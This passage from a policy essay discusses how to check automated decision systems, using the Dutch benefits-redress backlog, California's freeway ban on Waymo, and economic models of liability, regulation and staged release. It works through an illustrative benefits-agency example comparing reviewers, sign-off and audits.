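A quick first check turned away 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims. Courts set the redress office a deadline 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of them. Wrongful approvals may be just as common as wrongful rejections. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports a finding by the newspaper *NRC*, based on seven people closely involved in the assessments, that the ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 or more each, that would be at least €600 million. The ministry is not asking for the money back, but the extra cases delayed help for real victims. A generous flat payment was a reasonable response to years of mistrust, but it also gave people a strong reason to apply, and the office lacked the staff to assess all the applications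 quickly.

Parents who lost a home or a job can claim further damages. About 19,000 had applied by March 2026, and the authorities had settled 3,300 claims. In September the state secretary warned that the government might miss its target of finishing by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reported that the more popular of the two routes was handling about 300 claims a month and needed to reach 675. The cost may also rise. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, and three members of parliament have asked the government about it (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

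Much of this expense comes from delay. If a parent gets a wrongly reclaimed allowance back within a month, that money and an apology are mostly enough. Ten years later, someone has to work out whether the debt caused a divorce or the loss of a business, which no formula does well.

### Waymo's freeway ban

California took six days to act against Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then paused its freeway rides in other states too.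 The company says the construction-zone incident caused no collisions or injuries.

The DMV could move fast because Waymo needs its permission to operate. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the DMV added a freeway restriction to the company's permit, and that the restriction stays until Waymo demonstrates that it has fixed the problem. Nobody had to prove damage in court first. Robodebt's victims, by contrast, had to show one at a time that the government was wrong. No outside body had issued a permit for Robodebt or the Dutch risk model, so none could withdraw one.

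US vehicle manufacturers have to report safety defects to the federal government. In its June report, Waymo described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones, so the DMV could treat the November incident as a recurrence.

The fault was also easy to see and count. Anyone watching a car drive into a closed lane knows that something has gone wrong, and a video of the highway patrol incident spread widely. A wrongful debt letter is harder to spot because it looks like a correct one, and the person who receives it may believe it.

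Stopping the cars also cost the public little. The DMV left Waymo free to carry passengers on city streets, where its overall safety record is good. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) calculated from federal data that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling. A regulator that stopped a benefits system completely could leave applicants waiting for months unless caseworkers were ready to take over. (This excuse was not available for Robodebt, since suspending debt collection would have harmed no claimant.)

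The response looks slower when measured from April and May, when Waymo's cars failed to recognise construction zones and ramp closures. The company paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* adds that the cars returned to freeways in July. Four months later they were driving into construction zones again.

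For this kind of car, a recall usually means a software update, which may not work. Waymo had this problem in 2025, after its cars drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* notes that the cars had already received the new software by the time the recall became public. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, still counted at least five violations after Waymo had told it of a fix. The district could contradict the company because it kept its own count. As with medical devices, a recall record shows only the faults that somebody found, and doesn't show whether the repair worked.

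The DMV's order is stronger than those recalls because Waymo must produce evidence before its cars can return. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the order "more of a firm hand than we've seen before."

Lawmakers could give a benefits regulator similar powers. The agency would need a permit for its system and would send the regulator a monthly estimate of wrong refusals, taken from its lawyers' random sample. If the estimate stayed above the 3% limit the director accepted at sign-off, the regulator could suspend automatic refusals while approvals continued. The regulator would also need the power to order back payments, because a suspension would not help people the system had already refused.

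## Choosing the mix of checks for a given system

A regulator that can suspend a system and also order back payments has to decide how much to rely on each power. The director of the benefits agency similarly has to divide staff time between preventing wrong refusals and finding and correcting them later. Economists have studied this problem for more than 40 years, mostly in relation to factories, medicines and toxic waste.

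### Acting before harm or after it

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared safety regulation, which sets precautions in advance, with liability, which makes people pay for harm they have caused. The choice depends on four things:

- whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk
- whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do
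- whether the firm might never face a lawsuit
- how much each method costs to run

Liability works better when firms know more than the regulator, because the prospect of paying gives them a reason to use what they know. Regulation works better when firms can't pay or their victims are unlikely to sue. Either can cost less to run. Shavell (2008) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that liability costs nothing until somebody suffers harm, but that lawsuits then use up a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Broadly, liability suits ordinary accidents, and regulation suits large hazards to health and the environment.

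The benefits agency has to rely mostly on checks other than lawsuits. Three-quarters of wrongly refused applicants don't ask for a review, so few would go to court. Someone who has lost $600 won't pay a lawyer $2,000 to recover it, even if a $6 precaution would have prevented the loss. There are still reasons to use liability, since the agency's software firm knows its model better than any regulator could, and money can largely repair the harm of a wrong refusal.

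Combining the two methods can be better than choosing one. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that each firm knows how much harm it could do. The regulator knows how the possible harm varies across firms but can't tell which firm is which, so it has to set one standard for everyone. If a firm spends *x* on precautions, *p*(*x*) is its chance of causing an accident and *h* is the harm, the best level of spending minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under liability, the firm instead minimises

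*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *q* is the chance of a lawsuit and *y* is everything the firm owns. It therefore spends too little if it might escape a lawsuit or couldn't pay in full.

Suppose two software firms each have a 1/(1 + *x*) chance of selling a seriously faulty product, where *x* is that firm's spending on testing, in thousands of dollars. A fault would do $100,000 of harm at one firm and $900,000 at the other. Both could pay for the harm, and the chance of a lawsuit is 64%.

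| Rule | Low-risk firm spends | High-risk firm spends | Testing plus expected harm, both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ideal | $9,000 | $29,000 | $78,000 |
| Liability alone | $7,000 | $23,000 | $80,000 |
| One standard alone | $21,400 | $21,400 | $87,400 |
| Liability and a standard | $9,000 | $23,000 | $79,500 |

The standard alone makes the low-risk firm spend more than twice as much as it should, while the high-risk firm still spends too little. Once liability is in place, the regulator can lower the standard from $21,400 to $9,000, because the high-risk firm already spends more than that to avoid paying damages. Using both is only slightly better than liability alone here, but the gain depends on the firms' wealth. If neither had more than $100,000, each would spend only $7,000 under liability, and the total cost would rise to $139,000. The regulator would then do best to return to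 the $21,400 standard, and liability would add nothing.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a different reason to combine them. Under negligence, the usual legal rule, a firm pays only if a court decides that it took too little care, and the firm can't be sure beforehand where the court will draw the line. If it has a good idea where the line will be, a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of losing, so it may take more care than it should. If it has very little idea, extra care hardly changes its chances, so it may take too little. A safety standard can correct this, and again it should be lower than a standard used alone. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology with a very uncertain line in an earlier version of the paper. AI is probably in the same position now, since few courts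 have decided how much testing a benefits system needs.

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects to both arguments. In the model by Kolstad and colleagues, the regulator could get the best result with a standard alone, so the model can't explain why anyone would use liability. Shavell's result depends on courts failing to correct for the firms that escape liability. In the example above, a court could divide the damages by 0.64, and both firms would then spend the ideal amount without a standard, as long as the high-risk firm could pay $1.4 million.

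A better reason for using both standards and liability, given by Schmitz, is that some firms are much richer than others. A standard controls firms with too little money to fear a lawsuit, while liability makes rich firms do more than the standard requires. This argument fits AI well because the companies selling it range from start-ups with a few employees to some of the richest in the world. A regulator could instead set a separate standard for each level of wealth, but Schmitz notes that this might violate equal treatment under the law.

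### Two economic models of releasing AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but might turn out to be disastrous. In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it arrives after 20 years on average. When it arrives, half of the industries using the technology can't go back to the old one. A more capable technology also does more damage.

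On these assumptions, industries should adopt the technology gradually, over about 40 years if it raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and over almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Adoption should be slower in the second case because a faster-growing technology would do more damage in a disaster, and because in the model a short delay sacrifices little compared with the growth still to come.

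Adoption is slow partly because an uneventful year provides so little reassurance. After *t* years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming is

0.2*e*^(−0.05*t*) / (0.2*e*^(−0.05*t*) + 0.8)

which is 19% after one year, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40.

The 40 and 60 years are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. Their most questionable assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few people use the technology. But the benefits agency would learn very little about its system by leaving it switched off. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use a technology safely, which could justify trying it in a few industries. Their example also assumes that a year's delay reduces a benefit's value to a household by only about 4%, but a family that needs rent money this winter could lose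 its home if it has to wait.

The more robust result is that private firms adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each industry could correct this. If the government can't set such taxes, it can still help by keeping the technology out of the industries where it could do the most damage until the risk looks low enough.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, start from a disagreement between developer and regulator about risk. Suppose a product would earn its developer $3 million but might do $100 million of harm. The developer thinks the chance of harm is 1%, so it expects to pay $1 million in damages and releases the product. The regulator thinks the chance is 5%, which makes the expected harm $5 million, and would rather keep the product off the market. Liability wouldn't prevent the release even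 if the developer were certain to pay for any harm, because the developer thinks harm is unlikely. A tax adjusted to each developer's beliefs would work, but developers could reduce it by pretending to be more worried than they are.

Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that if the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator should require a trial with a limited number of users and then approve or withdraw the product. If the regulator and the developer agree about the risk and the developer can pay, liability alone is enough. They assume a single developer, a trial that can reveal the risk and a release that the regulator can reverse. They also measure success by the regulator's beliefs, so their model can't show how much people lose when the regulator is wrong.

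Small changes in such models can reverse the advice. In the 2023 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best result. These models are more useful for identifying which facts matter than for choosing a policy, and somebody responsible for a system can find out most of those facts.

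### Questions to ask about a system

The choice of checks depends partly on whether the harm can be undone. A benefits agency can pay missed benefits a month later, and most families will recover, but it can't reverse an eviction. If repair is cheap and quick, review on request and a regular audit may be enough. Otherwise, somebody has to check the output before it takes effect, or the system shouldn't be able to take that step at all. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that combining regulation and liability can be best when payment only partly compensates the victim, as after a death or serious injury.

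**How often do errors occur?** Reviewing every decision works badly when errors are rare. If only one refusal in 1,000 were wrong, the agency's reviewers would overturn about 83 correct refusals for every wrong one they fixed. Rare errors are also hard to find in a sample. Redesigning the system or limiting what it can do is usually better, because neither depends on anyone spotting individual errors.

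The right check depends partly on whether an error is visible in a single decision or only across many. A caseworker can see that the system misread a payslip. But only totals can show that it refuses too many people with two part-time jobs, so finding that fault requires monitoring or an audit. If nobody knows which kind of error matters most, the agency should start with a random sample, which can reveal both.

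Checks should run at least as often as the system changes. If the provider updates the system every month, a yearly audit covers a mix of 12 versions, most of which are no longer in use. If more frequent checks are too expensive, the agency can ask the provider to update the system less often.

Making an organisation pay for harm is most useful if it can reduce the risk. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) compared liability for developers with liability for the organisations that operate their systems. They found that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. The contract should therefore make the agency responsible for its checks and the software firm responsible for faults in the model.

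Insurance can help a small firm pay. Shavell's overview explains that an insurer can charge careless firms more if it can see how careful each firm is. Otherwise, insurance may weaken a firm's reason to take care. Guerreiro and colleagues also report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies.

Chan (2026) points out in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* that developers can design the records on which their future liability depends. A firm that expects lawsuits might log less, or add a warning to every output so that it can blame the doctor or caseworker for ignoring it. The agency should therefore decide what the system records, rather than leave that to the developer.

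The answers can differ greatly between systems, even within the same agency:

| | Sorting the agency's post | Deciding benefits | A frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Yes, usually within a day | Mostly, if the money comes soon | Not in the worst cases |
| How often do errors occur? | Often | In one refusal in 15 | The worst ones are very rare |
| What reveals them? | One misdirected letter | A single file or a pattern, depending on the fault | Tests and near misses, if anyone looks |
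| How fast does the system change? | Slowly | Every few months | Every few months, with new uses in between |
| Who can pay? | The agency, easily | The agency, but perhaps not the firm | Nobody, in the worst cases |
| Main checks | Complaints and an occasional audit | Sign-off, some review, monitoring and audit | Tests and limits before release, then monitoring |

### What each mix would do for the benefits agency

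The agency's figures make it possible to compare reviewers, a sign-off and a yearly audit over the same year. The comparison rests on these assumptions, all of them invented:

- With no checks, the system would wrongly refuse 2,000 people a year, 200 of them because it mishandles two part-time jobs. Nothing else about the system or the applicants changes during the year.
- Reviewers spend ten minutes on each refusal before the letter goes out. They overturn 60% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the correct ones, whichever refusals they review.
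- For the sign-off, lawyers decide 3,000 old applications afresh at 45 minutes each. They notice the fault with two jobs, and the firm fixes it before release. The sign-off lasts two years, so each year bears half of its 2,250 hours.
- At the end of the year, the auditor has lawyers decide 600 random refusals again, also at 45 minutes each. If the fault with two jobs is still there, they find it and decide all 700 refusals of people with two jobs again. The agency then pays everyone they identify.
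- The lawyers make no mistakes, and the hours leave out writing reports and repairing the software.

The last row of the table shows a cheaper combination, in which reviewers see only the 6,000 refusals the system is least confident about. These include 800 of the wrong refusals, and the fault involving two jobs caused 80 of those.

| Checks | Wrong refusals that take effect | Wrong refusals left after the audit, if any | Correct refusals overturned | Staff hours a year |
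|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewers only | 800 | 800 | 1,400 | 5,000 |
| Sign-off only | 1,800 | 1,800 | 0 | 1,125 |
| Yearly audit only | 2,000 | 1,764 | 0 | 975 |
| All three, with every refusal reviewed | 720 | 704 | 1,400 | 6,540 |
| All three, with the least confident refusals reviewed | 1,368 | 1,340 | 260 | 2,560 |

Reviewers alone prevent far more wrong refusals than a sign-off or an audit alone, but they take the most time and give benefits to 1,400 ineligible people. An audit corrects about as many mistakes per hour as the reviewers do, but the 236 people it helps have gone without their money for up to a year.

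Using all three checks and reviewing every refusal leaves the fewest wrong refusals. The combination that takes less time produces the fewest mistakes overall, with 1,340 wrong refusals and 260 wrong approvals. Reviewing every refusal is better only if a wrong refusal is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a wrong approval, and if the agency can find nearly 4,000 more hours. Many people would agree that a wrong refusal is that much worse, since it can make a family lose its home. The extra hours are harder to justify, because the director could use them for something else.

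The table undervalues checks that look for changes, such as monitoring, because it assumes that nothing changes. A lawyer who re-decided 50 refusals a week would need about 1,875 hours a year. If the firm sent the faulty update that adds 1,000 wrong refusals a year, the lawyer would probably notice after about 185 of them, compared with 500 on average for a yearly audit. A reasonable plan for the agency would therefore be the combination that takes fewer hours, plus one lawyer on monitoring. This would take about 4,400 hours a year in total, which is still less than reviewing every refusal.

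The table also understates the value of a sign-off, because the agency happened to be buying a fairly good system with one fault that the lawyers could find. If the firm had offered a system that wrongly refused 6% of applicants, the sign-off would have kept it out of use and prevented far more than 200 mistakes.

The result depends most on how many errors the reviewers catch. If a test with planted errors showed that reviewers overturn only 30% of wrong refusals, reviewing everything would fix 600 mistakes and create 1,400. The agency should measure that rate before it commits 5,000 hours a year to reviewing.

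### Why two checks can miss the same errors

Multiplying the effects of separate checks can overstate their combined effect, because two checks may catch the same fault. At the agency, the sign-off alone leaves 90% of the wrong refusals, the reviewers alone leave 40%, and the audit alone leaves about 88%. Multiplying these percentages gives 32%, or 635 people still wrongly refused. The figure in the table is 704, because the sign-off has already removed the fault that the audit would otherwise have found. After the other two checks, the audit takes 450 hours to find only 16 more people.

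The error can be much larger than that. Suppose two checks each miss 40% of wrong refusals. If they are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If they miss exactly the same cases, both miss 40%, and the second check achieves nothing. For the agency's 2,000 wrong refusals, that is the difference between 320 people and 800. In general, if the checks miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the errors, the share that gets past both is

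*m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. With both shares at 40%, this is 16% plus 24% of *r*, so a correlation of 0.5 lets through 28%.

Two reviewers can miss the same errors even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to see. Suppose half of the wrong refusals are easy to spot, and each reviewer misses 10% of those, while the other half are hard, and each reviewer misses 70%. Each reviewer then misses 40% overall. Both reviewers miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% of all errors, compared with 16% if every error were equally hard to see.

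Checks are more independent if they use different evidence. A second caseworker who reads the same misleading payslip is likely to make the same mistake, but comparing the payslip with tax records may reveal it. The second person should not see the first person's answer before deciding. Different methods also help, because someone comparing totals can find a bias that no individual file reveals. A second AI system may add less than it seems to, especially if its developer trained it on similar data. Shared incentives can also make checks less independent, since two reviewers with the same target for clearing the backlog may both approve the files that take longest without checking them properly.

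Two checks can together miss fewer errors than independent checks would if each is good at catching what the other tends to miss. If one catches every misread document and the other catches every biased rule, each could miss 40% of these errors while together they miss none. Adding a mediocre check of a new kind is therefore often better than adding another good one of the same kind.

The agency can measure the overlap by putting the same planted errors through both checks. Suppose it plants 250 wrong refusals, and each check misses 100. An overlap of 40 misses would mean the checks are independent, but if they share 90, the agency should replace one of them. It should run this test under normal conditions, because a caseworker who knows that a colleague will look again may read less carefully.

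### When nobody could pay for the harm

A frontier model might fail in a way that no one can repair. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that general-purpose models can be dangerous because of their capabilities, whatever their developers intended. The worst harms, such as a deliberately released disease, might happen once or never, so an auditor would have no series of mistakes to sample.

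Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $100 million. Liability gives it no reason to spend more than $100 million a year on removing the danger, although removing it would be worth up to $1 billion a year. Raising the damages wouldn't help, because the developer couldn't pay any more. If people had died, no payment would compensate them.

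In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) modelled products such as self-driving cars, which cause ordinary accidents but might also pose an extreme risk. They found that making producers pay more than the actual harm from ordinary accidents can be beneficial. But liability can't produce the best result when research could reduce the extreme risk, and in a later version of the paper they conclude that regulation limiting that risk can work better.

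Some writers have tried to make liability work for catastrophes. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) argues for strict liability, under which developers of the most powerful models would pay even if they hadn't been careless. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but developers would have no more money to pay them. Friedman (2025) proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the same idea, with the companies together covering whatever the responsible one can't pay, much as US insurers jointly protect the customers of an insurer that fails. If five companies had $100 billion each, they could cover half of the $1 trillion. The stronger argument for the proposal is that shared liability would give companies a reason to watch one another.

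An essay in Noema suggests that when an AI system does minor harm in a way that could easily have led to a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the danger the company created. This is promising because, after a near miss, the company would still exist and could pay. But somebody has to discover the near miss and show how bad it could have been. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which often only they can find. Ramakrishnan still defends negligence law as a basis for AI liability, but wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate and reduce the dangers.

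For the worst harms, then, the important checks have to come before release. A limited trial can be one of them. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of the trials they recommend. The developer can end such a trial because the model stays on the developer's computers. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them and no authority can recall them.

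Guerreiro and colleagues advise allowing an irreversible release only if its expected benefits at least equal its expected harm. They treat irreversibility as if the future didn't count, so a trial would add nothing. In practice, a developer could run a reversible trial first and decide afterwards whether to release the weights. Even a good result wouldn't rule out a very rare disaster, so limits on who can use the model and what it can do would still matter.

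### The costs of strict approval

Delay can also do harm. Suppose the agency's caseworkers wrongly refuse 4% of applicants without the system, compared with 2% for the system. Each working week of delay then causes about 40 extra wrong refusals. If the sign-off test holds up the launch for ten weeks, that is about 400 people, as many as the test spares from wrong refusal over the next two years by exposing the fault with two jobs. If a regulator took a year to repeat the test, the delay would do much more harm than the test would prevent.

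This argument depends on the system being better than what it replaces. If the caseworkers wrongly refused only 1% of applicants, each week of delay would instead prevent about 20 mistakes. The director won't know whether the system or the caseworkers make fewer mistakes until somebody has tested both. A short test is therefore easy to defend, but caution alone isn't a good enough reason to run a second, long one.

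Approval before release is also a poor way to find some kinds of harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated checks before release can't reliably predict harms that emerge only when people use a system, and that researchers have neglected what should happen afterwards. This is a good reason to keep money and staff for monitoring and repair. The argument is less persuasive for harms that no one can repair, because finding them afterwards is of little use.

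Regulators also have to choose when to write the rules. According to *Radical Optionality*, acting too early can stifle innovation or lock in bad rules, while regulators who act too late may have lost the chance to govern the technology. Rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them would make acting early less risky, but would also give companies regular opportunities to weaken them.

Approval can favour large firms because much of its cost is the same for every firm. If approval costs $500,000, a software firm with 50 customers can recover that at $10,000 each, while a newcomer has to recover the full amount from its first customer. The agency might end up with only one possible supplier, which would make it harder to reject a bad update or replace a faulty system. Guerreiro and colleagues also list regulatory capture among the risks of regulating AI.

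Lowering the cost of the test would be a better remedy than exempting small firms from it, because a wrong refusal from a small firm's system does just as much harm, and a small firm is less able to pay for that harm. Once the agency's lawyers have decided 3,000 old applications afresh, the agency can use their answers to test every system on offer, as long as it keeps the cases secret. A newcomer would then pay for little more than running its software, and the director could compare the bidders' error rates before signing a contract.
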